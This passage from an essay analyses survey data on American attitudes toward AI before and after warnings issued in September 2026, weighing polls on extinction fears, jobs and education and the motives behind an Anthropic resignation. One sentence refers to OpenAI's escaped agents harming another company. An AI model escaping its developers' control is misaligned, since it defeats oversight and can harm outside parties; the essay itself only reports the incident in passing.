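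Before the warnings, fear of extinction had little to do with how important people considered AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI would probably cause human extinction, and 25 percent thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Six percent of all voters ranked it that highly. These figures imply a rate of about 7 percent among those who expected extinction and between 5 and 6 percent among everyone else. Perhaps many who expected extinction thought voting could not prevent it.

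Other worries were also growing before September. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62 to 75 percent. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported a similar trend in August. Pew's October survey found growing concern about AI in schools, but the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had already found a similar rise by March, when 64 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54 percent a year earlier. A researcher who compared only 2025 with October 2026 could easily attribute changes that were already under way to the September warnings.

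There is also no obvious control group. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes rising concern in Britain in the week of the warnings, so we cannot use British opinion to estimate what Americans would have thought without them. Comparing the 69 percent of Americans who followed the news with the rest would not help either, because people who were already worried were probably more likely to follow it. The dispute over data centers was also at its height, and it seems a more likely cause of the rise in environmental concern than a resignation at Anthropic.

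Hardly anyone in the general public could say the events behind the warnings had harmed them, since the known victim of OpenAI's escaped agents was another company. Many more people feared future harm to themselves or others. Coxon resigned, which is hard to explain as self-protection because leaving could barely change his own chance of survival. He may have wanted to protect other people or avoid contributing to something he thought was wrong. The company leaders' motives are more ambiguous, since a slowdown that applied to everyone could also protect them from competitors.

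It is too early to know whether the public's attention will last. Pew ran its survey about a month after the warnings. The Ipsos poll of April 2011 recorded alarm about as soon after Fukushima, and much of that alarm later faded in most countries. But Fukushima was a single accident, while new AI incidents could keep the subject in the news.
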